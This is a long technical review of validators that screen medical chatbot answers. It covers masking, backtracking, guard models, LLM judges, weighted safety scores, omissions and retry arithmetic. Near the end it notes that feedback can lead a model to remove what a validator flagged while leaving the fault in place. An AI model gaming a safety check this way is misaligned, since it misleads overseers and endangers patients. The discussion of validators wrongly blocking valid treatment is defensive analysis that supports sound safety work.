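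A bariatric surgeon rated 105 answers from each system. The version built on Llama3-8B averaged 4.51 out of 5, while the same model given retrieved text in its prompt averaged 4.02. The comparison can't show whether the word ban helped or hurt, because the two systems also differed in how they retrieved evidence and updated the model.

Banning drug names has a similar flaw. For the child with the abscess and the penicillin allergy, a mask on "amoxicillin" would prevent the model from recommending the drug, but also from warning against it. After "Do not give the child", the model would have to name another drug, perhaps azithromycin, making the warning false. The banned combination could still appear under its brand name, "Augmentin", unless someone had also banned that name.

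### Checking unfinished text

Some methods fall between masking and whole-answer rejection. They check the text at intervals and rewrite only the latest part. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes token-level rejection, in which the model proposes a token and a checker tests whether the text so far could still become an acceptable answer. If not, the model proposes another token.

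Token-level rejection can take far fewer calls to the model than whole-answer rejection. Suppose a model writes zeros and ones at random and the only acceptable text is a string of D zeros. Botta and colleagues prove that whole-answer rejection needs 2ᴰ × D calls on average, while token-level rejection with a perfect checker needs 2D. For a string of 20 zeros, that's about 21 million calls compared with 40. They also prove that token-level rejection doesn't preserve the model's own proportions. It has the same bias as masking, for the same reason.

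Redrawing one token may not help if the mistake came earlier. Botta and colleagues therefore let the software backtrack. When the checker finds a problem, the software erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the model's most likely choices. They tested this on a small model that completes strings of brackets, starting from points where it tended to make mistakes. Accuracy rose from 33% to 92% when the software could backtrack four times and erase six tokens each time.

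The gains were smaller on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama wrote test cases for a simple program. The share of distinct, correct test cases rose from 66.0% without backtracking to 71.4% with up to four backtracks of four tokens each, but fell to 62.2% when each backtrack erased ten tokens. Even with a perfect checker, raising the limit from four backtracks to ten didn't help (71.9% with four, 71.7% with ten). Botta and colleagues suspect that the model had become the bottleneck, and that forcing it to rewrite more text gave it more chances to make mistakes.

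They also found that it was better to backtrack only when the checker rated an error as very likely. The checker estimated the probability that the text so far was correct. With the same checker and number of retries, backtracking when this estimate was below 0.1 gave 71.4%, while the stricter threshold of 0.5 gave 67.6%.

Filling the gap with the most likely tokens works if the model's errors come from random sampling, but not if the error is itself the most likely output. In the antibiotic example, the software would erase "amoxicillin clavulanate" and write it again until it reached its backtrack limit and stopped checking.

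Checkers of partial text also make mistakes, and small ones can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, in which a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The checker scores how likely the text so far is to end up acceptable, but it slightly overrates any text that ends in *a*. If it overrates these texts by 10%, the model writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, that produces about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, while chance alone would typically move the count by only about 16.

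Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, called VGB, backtracks at random. At each step, the software may add a token, erase one or leave the text unchanged, with probabilities that depend on the model and the checker. They prove that if the check on complete texts is exact and the scores for partial texts are wrong by no more than a fixed factor, the output distribution can be made as close as desired to the model's own distribution over acceptable texts, so errors no longer grow with length. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square if a known improvement is used.

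In this proof, "exact" means only that VGB preserves the model's proportions among the texts that the final check accepts. If a medical validator wrongly accepts a dangerous dose, VGB will produce that dose as often, relative to other accepted texts, as the model would.

In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences written with VGB more coherent than those written with masking across a broad range of settings. Qwen-2.5-0.5B is a very small model and the rule is artificial, but the result is some evidence that masking can make text less coherent as well as distort its statistics.

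In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) work with larger blocks. Their system holds back the latest 40 tokens while a second model, the guard, checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the software erases the hidden tokens and the model writes new ones, up to five times. They tested the system with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a set of general safety prompts.

Erasing and resampling alone left 10.06% of responses harmful, compared with 12.28% in a pilot study with the same model and no intervention, so retrying without criticism barely helped. When the model first had to write a short criticism of its own response, the rate fell to 4.53%. The quality score fell slightly, from 58.3 to 56.0.

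With 20-token blocks, more retries soon stopped helping, and the harmful rate leveled off at around 4.5% even as the limit rose to 28 attempts. With larger blocks and a single retry, it fell to about 1%. A likely reason is that the text already written influences what the model writes next, and retrying a short block removes too little of it to change the answer's direction. Regenerating the whole answer avoids this problem because every attempt starts from the beginning.

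### Cost, delay and the whole regimen

The table compares how the methods would apply to medical advice. The entries on judging a regimen are inferences from how each method works, because none of the masking or backtracking experiments above tested prescriptions.

| Method | Computing cost | Delay before the user sees text | Can it judge a whole regimen? | Distortion of the model's preferences |
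|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer rejection | 1/P(pass) drafts on average | Until a complete draft passes | Yes | None among passing drafts, if attempts are independent |
| Masking | Close to ordinary writing | Almost none | No, though it can require certain fields | Sometimes large |
| VGB | Roughly the square or cube of the length | Until the text is complete | Only with a final check | None in theory, with an exact final check |
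| Block rollback (Hu and colleagues) | Guard checks and rewritten blocks | At least one block | Only the text so far | Not measured |

Masking is the fastest method. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained writing. In Özgü and colleagues' tests on formulas, masking took 2.97 seconds per output, compared with 3.40 for the model alone and 16.62 for a method that reduces distortion by repeated sampling. But masking's speed depends on rules that a parser can check quickly. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a method that allows any rule, such as a lookup in a drug database, and saves time by checking only some of the possible tokens. It needs more computation when the rule is more difficult.

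Rejecting whole answers has a reputation for being wasteful because researchers usually study it with rules that almost no output satisfies. Parys and colleagues cite acceptance rates below 1% in many structured tasks. Medical drafts pass far more often. Even with Ghafoor and colleagues' adversarial prompts, 23% to 28% of drafts passed.

With a 200-token answer and a 37% pass rate, the loop writes about 540 tokens on average. Ignoring constant factors, VGB would need roughly 40,000 steps even if the number of steps grows only with the square of the length. By this rough count, VGB takes less computation only if fewer than about one draft in 200 passes. Some questions may have a pass rate that low even when the average is high.

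Delay is a more serious drawback of the loop. The user waits for all 540 of those tokens, plus the validator, before seeing any text. With Hu and colleagues' self-criticism method, the wait averaged 57 tokens. But software that shows text early can't take it back, so if the guard finds a problem in the last line that makes the first line dangerous, the patient has already read the first line.

Prescriptions are particularly hard to check as they are written, because their safety depends on how the parts fit together. "Amoxicillin 250 mg" could be an ordinary dose for a child or an overdose, depending on how often the child takes it. A drug in the first sentence may interact with one in the last. Most importantly, an omission can't be detected until the answer is complete, because an answer that never mentions trouble breathing contains no bad token to block. A validator that checks the finished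 draft can catch all of these problems if its developers anticipated them.

Developers can also choose the whole set of drugs by optimization, or filter tokens with a guaranteed limit on needless interventions. Another option is to combine masking with a reject-and-regenerate loop. A mask could force the model to fill in a drug, a dose, a duration and a list of warning signs, and a validator could then score the completed form.

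A compulsory drug field would have helped the child with the abscess when the developers raised τ to 0.95, because it would have ruled out the draft that named no drug. But many children with toothache need no antibiotic, so the field would have to accept "none", and a strict validator would probably score "none" very highly.

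## What does the safety score measure, and what does it miss?

A validator can penalize a problem only if it has the relevant information and can recognize the problem. Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language-model judges differ in both respects, so a draft that passes one can fail another.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

Fixed rules compare the drugs and doses in a draft with the patient's record and a drug database. They give the same answer every time, and a developer can trace each rejection to a specific rule. But they miss any danger that no rule covers. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted single errors in correct runs of AI agents working in a test version of a hospital record system. In 38 runs, the error was that the agent ordered treatment without first looking up a lab test it should have checked. The benchmark's own grader, which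 applies fixed rules to the orders, accepted all 38.

Rule-based checks can also reject true claims. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote radiology documents for synthetic patients, and 11 rules checked each entry before the software saved it. The system rejected any claim about status that no rule covered, even if it was true.

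A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be unsafe. It can catch wording that no rule anticipates, but it may also block harmless text that resembles the unsafe examples. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two general safety classifiers, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma, on medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama-Guard blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Neither would help the child with the abscess unless it received the allergy record, because "amoxicillin 250 mg three times a day" is an ordinary prescription.

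A language-model judge scores the draft according to written instructions. It can take context into account, but only the context it receives. When Ghafouri's six judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and flagged the faulty ones no more often. Once they could also see the agent's actions and the data the record system had returned, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs and caught far more of the errors. Despite its medical training, MedGemma did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

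Developers can also use rules and judges together. In Ghafouri's test, the judges and a stricter rule checker with access to the full patient record together caught 97% of the planted errors. The test can't measure how many good runs the rule checker would reject, because a run had to pass that checker to count as correct.

Combining validators also combines their false rejections. In Eminovic and colleagues' simulation, which included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, serious errors occurred in 16.7% of tasks with rules alone and in 13.2% with rules plus a judge. But 64% to 68% of the actions these safeguards blocked would have been fine. The agents could revise a blocked action twice, and the share of tasks they completed successfully did not fall detectably.

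A threshold chosen for one judge may not suit another. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a comparison by Nasser in which each language-model judge was consistent with itself, but the judges barely agreed with each other on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A τ of 0.80 could be strict with one judge and lenient with another, so a developer who changes the judge has to choose τ again.

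### Why a weighted sum is risky

Many validators check several things and have to combine the results. Han and colleagues' dental system uses a weighted sum of dose, allergy and interaction scores. Suppose that the three weights are equal and that each score runs from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (no problem). These two drafts are invented:

| Draft | Dose | Allergy | Interaction | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
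| A drug the patient is allergic to | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| An acceptable drug with a small dose deviation and a minor interaction | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The patient could get either draft with τ at 0.60, but gets neither at 0.80. No threshold separates the two drafts, because a good dose score can offset a poor allergy score in the sum.

Giving allergies more weight separates these two drafts but leaves the same problem with overdoses. If allergy counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the first draft falls to 0.50 and the second rises to 0.75. But a huge overdose of an otherwise suitable drug, which scores 0 for dose and 1 for everything else, also gets 0.75.

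Equal weights are the best case. When three weights add up to one, at least one of them is a third or less, so a draft can fail that check completely and still score two-thirds or more. A threshold that catches every such failure must be above two-thirds, so it will also reject any acceptable draft that loses a third of its points to small faults.

The remedy is a veto that sets the whole score to zero if a draft recommends something absolutely contraindicated. The weighted sum then applies only to risks that vary in degree. With this change, the first draft scores 0 and the second still scores 0.67, so a threshold of 0.60 rejects the first and accepts the second.

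### What a veto costs when the record is wrong

A veto makes the system much more dependent on the patient's record, and allergy records are often poor. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at one Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Nausea and vomiting, which are usually side effects rather than allergies, were among the most common recorded reactions.

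Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. That may be optimistic, since a patient who received a drug didn't necessarily tolerate it, and the researchers acknowledge that staff may override alerts out of habit. Still, a validator that vetoed drugs based on these records would withhold many that patients had taken before.

Requiring an exact match between the drug and the recorded allergy would narrow the veto, since only 9.7% of the alerts had one. But it would also let through amoxicillin for the child with the abscess, because the child's record lists "penicillin", a different drug in the same class. It would probably be better to consider how severe the recorded reaction was and whether the patient has since taken the drug without trouble.

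Blocking a drug combination can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts nearly always improved prescribing. But in one study, an almost absolute block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

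### A score that needs the right answer

Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN-LLM*, describe a system that takes a patient's symptoms and vital signs, predicts the disease and writes a treatment plan. They define a Safety-Constrained Generation Score, which looks like a natural candidate for comparison with τ:

score = λ × BERTScore + (1 − λ) × (1 − interaction risk − antibiotic violation)

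BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The last two terms penalize dangerous drug combinations and breaches of antibiotic guidelines. λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much similarity counts relative to safety.

BERTScore compares the plan with a "gold-standard" response (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025, preprint). A new patient has no such response, and if one existed, the system could send it instead. The score can therefore be used to evaluate a system on past cases but not, as written, to decide whether to release a live answer.

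Because the score is a weighted sum, it also lets high similarity to the gold standard offset interaction risk. With λ at 0.5, a plan with a similarity of 0.95 and an interaction risk of 0.3 scores 0.825, the same as a plan with a similarity of 0.65 and no interaction risk. Setting λ to zero would remove the need for a gold standard, but a plan that recommended no drugs would then get a perfect score.

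On live output, the system runs three other checks:

- **Uncertainty.** The software repeats the diagnosis with parts of the network randomly switched off. If the results vary too much, an expert reviews the case.
- **Antibiotic rules.** If the plan breaks a rule, such as giving antibiotics for a probable viral infection, the software changes the prescription.
- **Interactions.** The software looks up the drugs through RxNorm, a US drug-naming database, and either corrects a dangerous combination or flags it for a pharmacist.

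These checks don't use the Safety-Constrained Generation Score or make the model write another draft. The published algorithm doesn't repeat the antibiotic check after changing a drug to fix an interaction. Its inputs don't include a list of the patient's current drugs or allergies, so it could easily miss an interaction with something the patient already takes.

The uncertainty check flags about 18% of cases, and for those the algorithm stops before writing a treatment plan. Hasan and colleagues report that the diagnosis was correct in 98% of test cases. If both figures describe the same cases, at least 16 of every 18 flagged diagnoses were correct, so most patients who wait for expert review already have the right diagnosis, though the review may still be worth the delay.

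### Random and systematic false rejections

Some false rejections are random, caused by an unlucky phrase or a small change in the judge's score between runs. Others are systematic, because the same rule penalizes a valid treatment however the model words it. For example, a rule might mark down every cephalosporin for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

Suppose two validators each reject 15% of valid drafts. One rejects them at random, so a patient whose draft is rejected has a good chance of having the next one accepted. The other always rejects one particular treatment, which is right for 15% of patients, so those patients will never get it from the system. A test that scores each draft once would show the same rejection rate for both validators. Developers can find out which kind they have by scoring the same valid drafts several times and in several wordings.

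Language-model judges can make systematic errors even when they can identify the relevant facts. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B as a judge of replies from mental-health chatbots. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, such as the 988 crisis line, the judge marked 55 (84.6%) as needing to add one. When asked instead to report the facts in each reply, the same model found the resource in 54 of those 55.

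The model could read the reply but applied the rule badly. The researchers' system therefore uses the model only to extract facts, and rules approved by two clinicians determine the verdict. However, the judge raised fewer false alarms about patients being in crisis than this system did.

### Doctors override most interaction alerts

Lists of drug interactions are a likely source of systematic false rejections, because a listed pair always triggers the rule, even if the patient needs both drugs. Hospital software has long shown prescribers alerts based on such lists. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of interaction alerts on average (range 55.4% to 95.7%).

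Prescribers at a Belgian university hospital overrode even most alerts about "very severe" interactions (88.2% of 38,409), according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. They overrode 92.4% of the most common alert, which concerned two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). Some of them may have been switching a patient from one to the other, which a simple list can't distinguish from giving both.

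An override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong, because busy doctors also dismiss good warnings. Researchers have therefore asked pharmacists and physicians to judge whether overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides were inappropriate. An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found that 0% to 95% of interaction overrides were appropriate. Even among studies in intensive care, the figures were 0%, 82% and 84%. These results differ too much for a developer to rely on any single figure for how often a listed interaction is acceptable.

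*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* provides a more useful estimate, from primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Providers overrode about 60% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, software that blocked the prescription at every alert would have made a false rejection about 41% of the time. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so the true figure could be different, and is probably higher.

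Developers can't just delete the list, because the other 158 overrides in the sample put patients at greater risk of heart damage, serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction) and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Doctors' reasons for overriding alerts suggest what information a better validator would need. In Poly and colleagues' review, common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient, the patient had tolerated the combination before, or there was no reasonable alternative. A rule that only matches drug names uses none of this information, so it would give the same score to a draft that combines two drugs carelessly and to one that combines them at a reduced dose with a blood test a week later.

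A doctor can dismiss an alert in a few seconds, but when a validator rejects a chatbot's draft, the patient usually doesn't know. A list that is merely annoying when it triggers alerts in a hospital could keep a lot of good treatment from patients if a developer used it to block drafts.

### Why omissions rarely lower the score

Most safety scores start from a perfect score and subtract points for problems in the text, so a missing recommendation does not lower the score. In a weighted sum like the dental one, a draft that names no drug gets a perfect score unless the developers add a rule for this case.

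In one of Hasan and colleagues' published examples, a 25-year-old man with a fever is vomiting blood. The system's plan recommends omeprazole (which reduces stomach acid), conditional treatment for a stomach infection, a bland diet and follow-up in four to six weeks. It doesn't tell him to get urgent care, although vomiting blood can be an emergency. When the system received nearly the same symptoms without his age, sex and temperature, it did recommend urgent care. Nothing in either plan would trigger the antibiotic or interaction checks, and the clinicians who reviewed the plans rated both "Appropriate".

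Omissions are hard to score because someone first has to list what the answer should have contained. Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 physician ratings to do this for 100 cases, or about 127 per case. They found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. With these lists, a language-model grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 compared with 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). So language models can detect omissions quite well when they have a list for the case, but there is no such list for a new patient.

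Without a list of critical actions to check for, the omission score depends heavily on the scoring instructions. Gringras had Gemini 3 Flash score omission harm from 0 to 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same responses using a more detailed protocol that checked for each critical action. Of the 551 responses that the detailed protocol marked down for omissions, Gemini gave 477 (86.6%) a score of 0. Two physicians who graded a sample using Gemini's instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the instructions, which limit the score to at most 1 when a refusal refers the user to actionable help.

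The detailed protocol may have been wrong, since it also relied on a language model and physicians had checked very few of its scores. In one case, a patient had ten days' supply of alprazolam (a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly) and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. The protocol scored this response 2 out of 4 for omission harm. Reasonable doctors could disagree about that score, but a validator that counted only dangerous statements wouldn't count the missing schedule.

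Asking a judge whether a draft is complete doesn't solve the problem either. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared language-model judges with clinicians on the completeness of medical chatbot answers. When a judge called an answer incomplete and the clinician disagreed, the judge's complaints were unrelated to the clinician's comments about 80% of the time. When a judge missed an omission the clinician had noticed, its explanation showed no sign that it had detected the problem in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the scoring method. A threshold on such a score could reject good answers over trivial complaints and release answers that lack something essential.

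Developers can't list the required advice for every patient, but they can write short lists for common dangerous complaints. A reply about vomiting blood would have to recommend emergency care, and a reply about a child's swollen face would have to mention drainage or extraction and the signs that mean going to the hospital. The plan with the bland diet would fail these requirements, and so would a fallback that reads "please contact a dentist".

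## Does trying again recover valid advice or release more unsafe advice?

Trying again does both, and the balance depends on three numbers: the share of the model's drafts that are valid (g), the chance that a valid draft passes the validator (s), and the chance that an unsafe draft passes (f). In the earlier count of 100 drafts, g was 0.80, s was 0.85 and f was 0.10.

### The arithmetic of a retry

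A single attempt releases a draft with probability

a = gs + (1 − g)f

where gs comes from valid drafts and (1 − g)f from unsafe ones. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − a)ᴺ, so the system releases something with probability

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

and the unsafe share of what it releases is

(1 − g)f / a

The last expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so retrying doesn't change the mix of valid and unsafe answers. It gives more patients an answer from that mix instead of the fallback.

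The table shows two invented cases with the same validator (s = 0.9, f = 0.2). In the easy case, 80% of the model's drafts are valid, compared with 10% in the hard case, which might involve a rare disease or a question that leaves out something important.

| | Valid answer | Unsafe answer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, one attempt | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Easy case, three attempts | 93.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
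| Hard case, one attempt | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Hard case, three attempts | 20.4% | 40.7% | 38.9% |

In the easy case, the two extra attempts add 18 valid answers for every unsafe one, which most developers would accept. In the hard case, they add two unsafe answers for every valid one. The validator catches 80% of unsafe drafts in both cases, so its detection rate does not show this difference. A developer who tests the loop only on questions the model handles well will conclude that retries release few unsafe answers.

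More attempts can't raise the valid share of released answers above gs/a, which is 94.7% in the easy case and 33.3% in the hard one. Raising this limit requires a better model or a better validator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula in different notation and calls the limit the precision ceiling.

The values of s and f used here are probably too favorable to the validator. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tested how well models judge individual steps of medical reasoning, using chains with planted errors. GPT-5.4 accepted 74% of the correct steps and 21% of the faulty ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 69% and 17.5%. Judging a step is different from judging a whole draft, but if a validator had GPT-5.4's rates, the easy case would give a valid answer 59% of the time after one attempt and 89% after three. Retries help more when the validator often rejects good drafts at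 random.

### Rejections that retrying can't repair

The formula uses the same s for every patient, but s is close to zero for a patient whose right treatment the validator always rejects, even if the average s is high.

Suppose that s is zero for such a patient and the other numbers are the same as in the easy case. The validator then rejects the right treatment every time the model writes it, and the only drafts that can get through are unsafe drafts that it fails to catch, so a is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. After three attempts, the patient has an 11.5% chance of an unsafe answer, an 88.5% chance of the fallback, and no chance of a valid answer. After ten attempts, the chance of an unsafe answer is 34%.

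Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, consider false rejections the lesser problem, because a system can generate more samples until a correct one passes. They acknowledge that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. They were studying computer programs, which can usually solve a problem in many ways. A patient may have only one or two suitable drugs, so a verifier seems much more likely to reject every correct option in medicine.

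Unsafe passes can also be systematic. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding judges, or running one judge several times and taking the majority verdict, would not catch most of these. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the precision ceiling whenever it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

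### Why a late pass deserves less trust

For any one question, the unsafe share of released answers is the same on the fifth attempt as on the first. Across many questions, that share rises with later attempts because the easy questions pass early and a greater proportion of those remaining are hard.

Suppose that 90% of questions are like the easy case and 10% are like the hard case. The loop then works out as follows:

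| Attempt | Questions still unanswered before it | Share of those that are hard | Unsafe share of answers released on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 11% | 51% | 22% |
| 4 | 5% | 76% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% | 53% |

Across all questions, allowing five attempts instead of one raises the share with a valid answer from 66% to 88% and the share with an unsafe answer from 5% to 10%. More than half of the answers released on the fifth attempt are unsafe, even though the overall unsafe share looks tolerable.

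Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real data when models from 2024 and earlier wrote programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each problem's original unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) as the validator, then used a much larger set of tests to find which passing programs were wrong. The false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for some other models. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between.

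They also built a simple model of the process. With values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, 42% of problems are hard at the outset. After one rejection, the chance that a problem is hard is about 83%, and the chance that the next passing program is wrong is about 42%, compared with 16% on the first attempt. (These three percentages follow from their published values.)

The experiment also penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, giving up earned nothing, and a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the scoring ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the system scored best by making no attempts at all. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed, and many of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by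 GPT-4o with any number of retries.

These unit tests never rejected a correct program, so the experiment can't show how much retrying recovers after false rejections. A medical loop whose validator made mostly random false rejections would gain more from retries than this one did.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured false passes in mathematics, where developers use repeated sampling to collect training examples. Human experts rechecked solutions that had passed an automatic verifier and judged 28% wrong when the pass came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Rao and colleagues attribute the false passes to "lucky guesses", in which flawed reasoning leads to the right final answer.

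Two language models that rechecked the solutions flagged far fewer false passes than the experts did. Among solutions that took five to eight attempts, the experts judged 49% wrong, while the models marked 24% and 13% wrong. Both models' rates still rose with the number of attempts, so a developer who audits late passes with a language model may see the right trend but badly underestimate how common false passes are.

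Retrying also helps less than an average success rate suggests when some questions are much harder than others. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Based on the measured success rates, the expected share is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model wouldn't help much, since Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems (the correlation between the two models' success rates is 0.80).

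A failure is therefore information about the question. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that a system with a fixed number of attempts to divide among many problems solves the most by trying every problem once before retrying any failures. This holds even with an imperfect verifier, provided that correct answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones. A medical chatbot can't make a patient wait while it answers everyone else, but it could treat a rejected draft as a reason to involve a clinician.

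All these measurements come from code, mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. The explanation should also apply to medicine, though the size of the effect may be very different, because it requires only that some questions are harder than others and that the validator makes mistakes.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Some systems use best-of-N selection, in which they write a fixed number of drafts, score them all and release the highest-scoring one. This method needs no threshold, so it works even with a judge whose scores are consistently too high or too low, as long as they rank the drafts correctly. But it always releases something, however bad the drafts are, unless the developers add a minimum score.

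Best-of-N selection also depends more heavily than a threshold loop on what the score measures. For the child with the abscess, a loop with τ at 0.80 releases the azithromycin draft (0.91) when it comes up, but best-of-N selection picks the draft that named no drug (0.99) whenever it is among the candidates. When the score ignores omissions, generating more drafts makes the selected one more likely to leave out advice. If 10% of drafts named no drug and these always scored highest, the best of five would name no drug 41% of the time, and the best of twenty 88% of the time.

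The main medical evidence for choosing among drafts uses a score that accounts for omissions. *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models* (Giuffrè, You and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to doctors' questions about bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Experts graded an answer as accurate only if it contained no errors, addressed the question and covered every critical point. The researchers then trained a small reward model on 7,150 graded answers to predict the experts' grade. For each question, their system writes five answers and releases the one with the highest predicted grade.

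The reward model matched the human grade for 87.9% of answers from GPT-4 with access to guidelines and 81.8% of answers from a version of GPT-4o trained on guidelines. Giuffrè and colleagues report that choosing among five answers improved GPT-4o's overall accuracy by a relative 8.36%. This doesn't match their table, in which accuracy rises from 52.9% to 59.8%, a relative gain of 13%.

Either way, the overall figure says little about normal use, because it averages over temperatures from 0 to 2. These are the results for GPT-4o by temperature:

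| Temperature | One answer | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | about 65% | 79.6% |
| Above 1.6 | 4.3% | 9.3% |

A developer would normally choose a temperature from the first row, where the gain is one percentage point.

That gain is much smaller than the loop formula would predict. At temperatures below 1.2, the reward model accepted 72.6% of GPT-4o's accurate answers and 10.7% of its inaccurate ones. With those rates and five independent attempts, a reject-and-regenerate loop would give an accurate answer about 98% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is a different procedure, but it uses the same scores and shouldn't do so much worse. The most likely explanation is that the attempts weren't independent. If GPT-4o misinterpreted a question, all five answers were probably wrong in the same way, especially at low temperatures, when they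 would have been nearly identical.

The 87.9% also probably overstates the reward model's performance, because the training and test answers came from different models but responded to the same 13 questions. Giuffrè and colleagues say they can't claim that the reward model would do as well on entirely different clinical questions.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of always answering. Selection more than doubled accuracy, but about 91% of the answers it released were still inaccurate. In this temperature range, the same reward model labeled 99.6% of inaccurate answers as bad. Used as a threshold, it would have blocked nearly all of these inaccurate answers and sent the fallback instead.

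*MedPRMBench* provides evidence against relying on the highest score. Three models with about 8 billion parameters each wrote 64 answers to every question in two medical exam datasets, and a reward model scored each answer by its weakest reasoning step. Picking the highest-scoring answer was less accurate than a majority vote among the 64 in five of the six comparisons. The largest loss was for Meerkat-8B on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where accuracy was 75.8% with voting and 70.1% with selection.

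A vote weighted by the scores beat the simple vote in all six comparisons, but by at most 1.1 percentage points, and only one of the gains was statistically significant. The scores therefore carried some information, but not enough to outweigh the agreement among the answers. Voting is much harder with 64 treatment plans than with multiple-choice answers from A to D, because the plans may agree on the drug but differ on the dose or the warning signs.

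Picking the highest-scoring draft from a larger sample gives the validator more chances to make an extreme mistake. In Iyengar's analysis, as the number of drafts grows, the accuracy of a threshold loop approaches the average accuracy of all the drafts that pass, while the accuracy of best-of-N selection approaches that of the drafts at the top of the scoring scale. Either method can be more accurate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work in which best-of-N selection stopped improving as the sample grew, and a method based on rejection eased the problem.

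### When the model learns why it failed

With feedback, the attempts are no longer independent, and g and f can change from one draft to the next. Feedback can raise g if the model corrects a real fault. It can also raise f if the model removes whatever the validator flagged but leaves the fault in place.

The table shows a second attempt at the same hard case after the first has failed, again with invented numbers. Helpful feedback raises the share of valid drafts from 10% to 60%. Harmful feedback leaves that share at 10% but raises an unsafe draft's chance of passing from 20% to 50%.

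| After two attempts | Valid answer | Unsafe answer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| Helpful feedback | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Harmful feedback | 16% | 51% | 34% |

Both kinds of feedback make the system answer more often, so a developer who tracks only the pass rate could mistake the harmful kind for an improvement.

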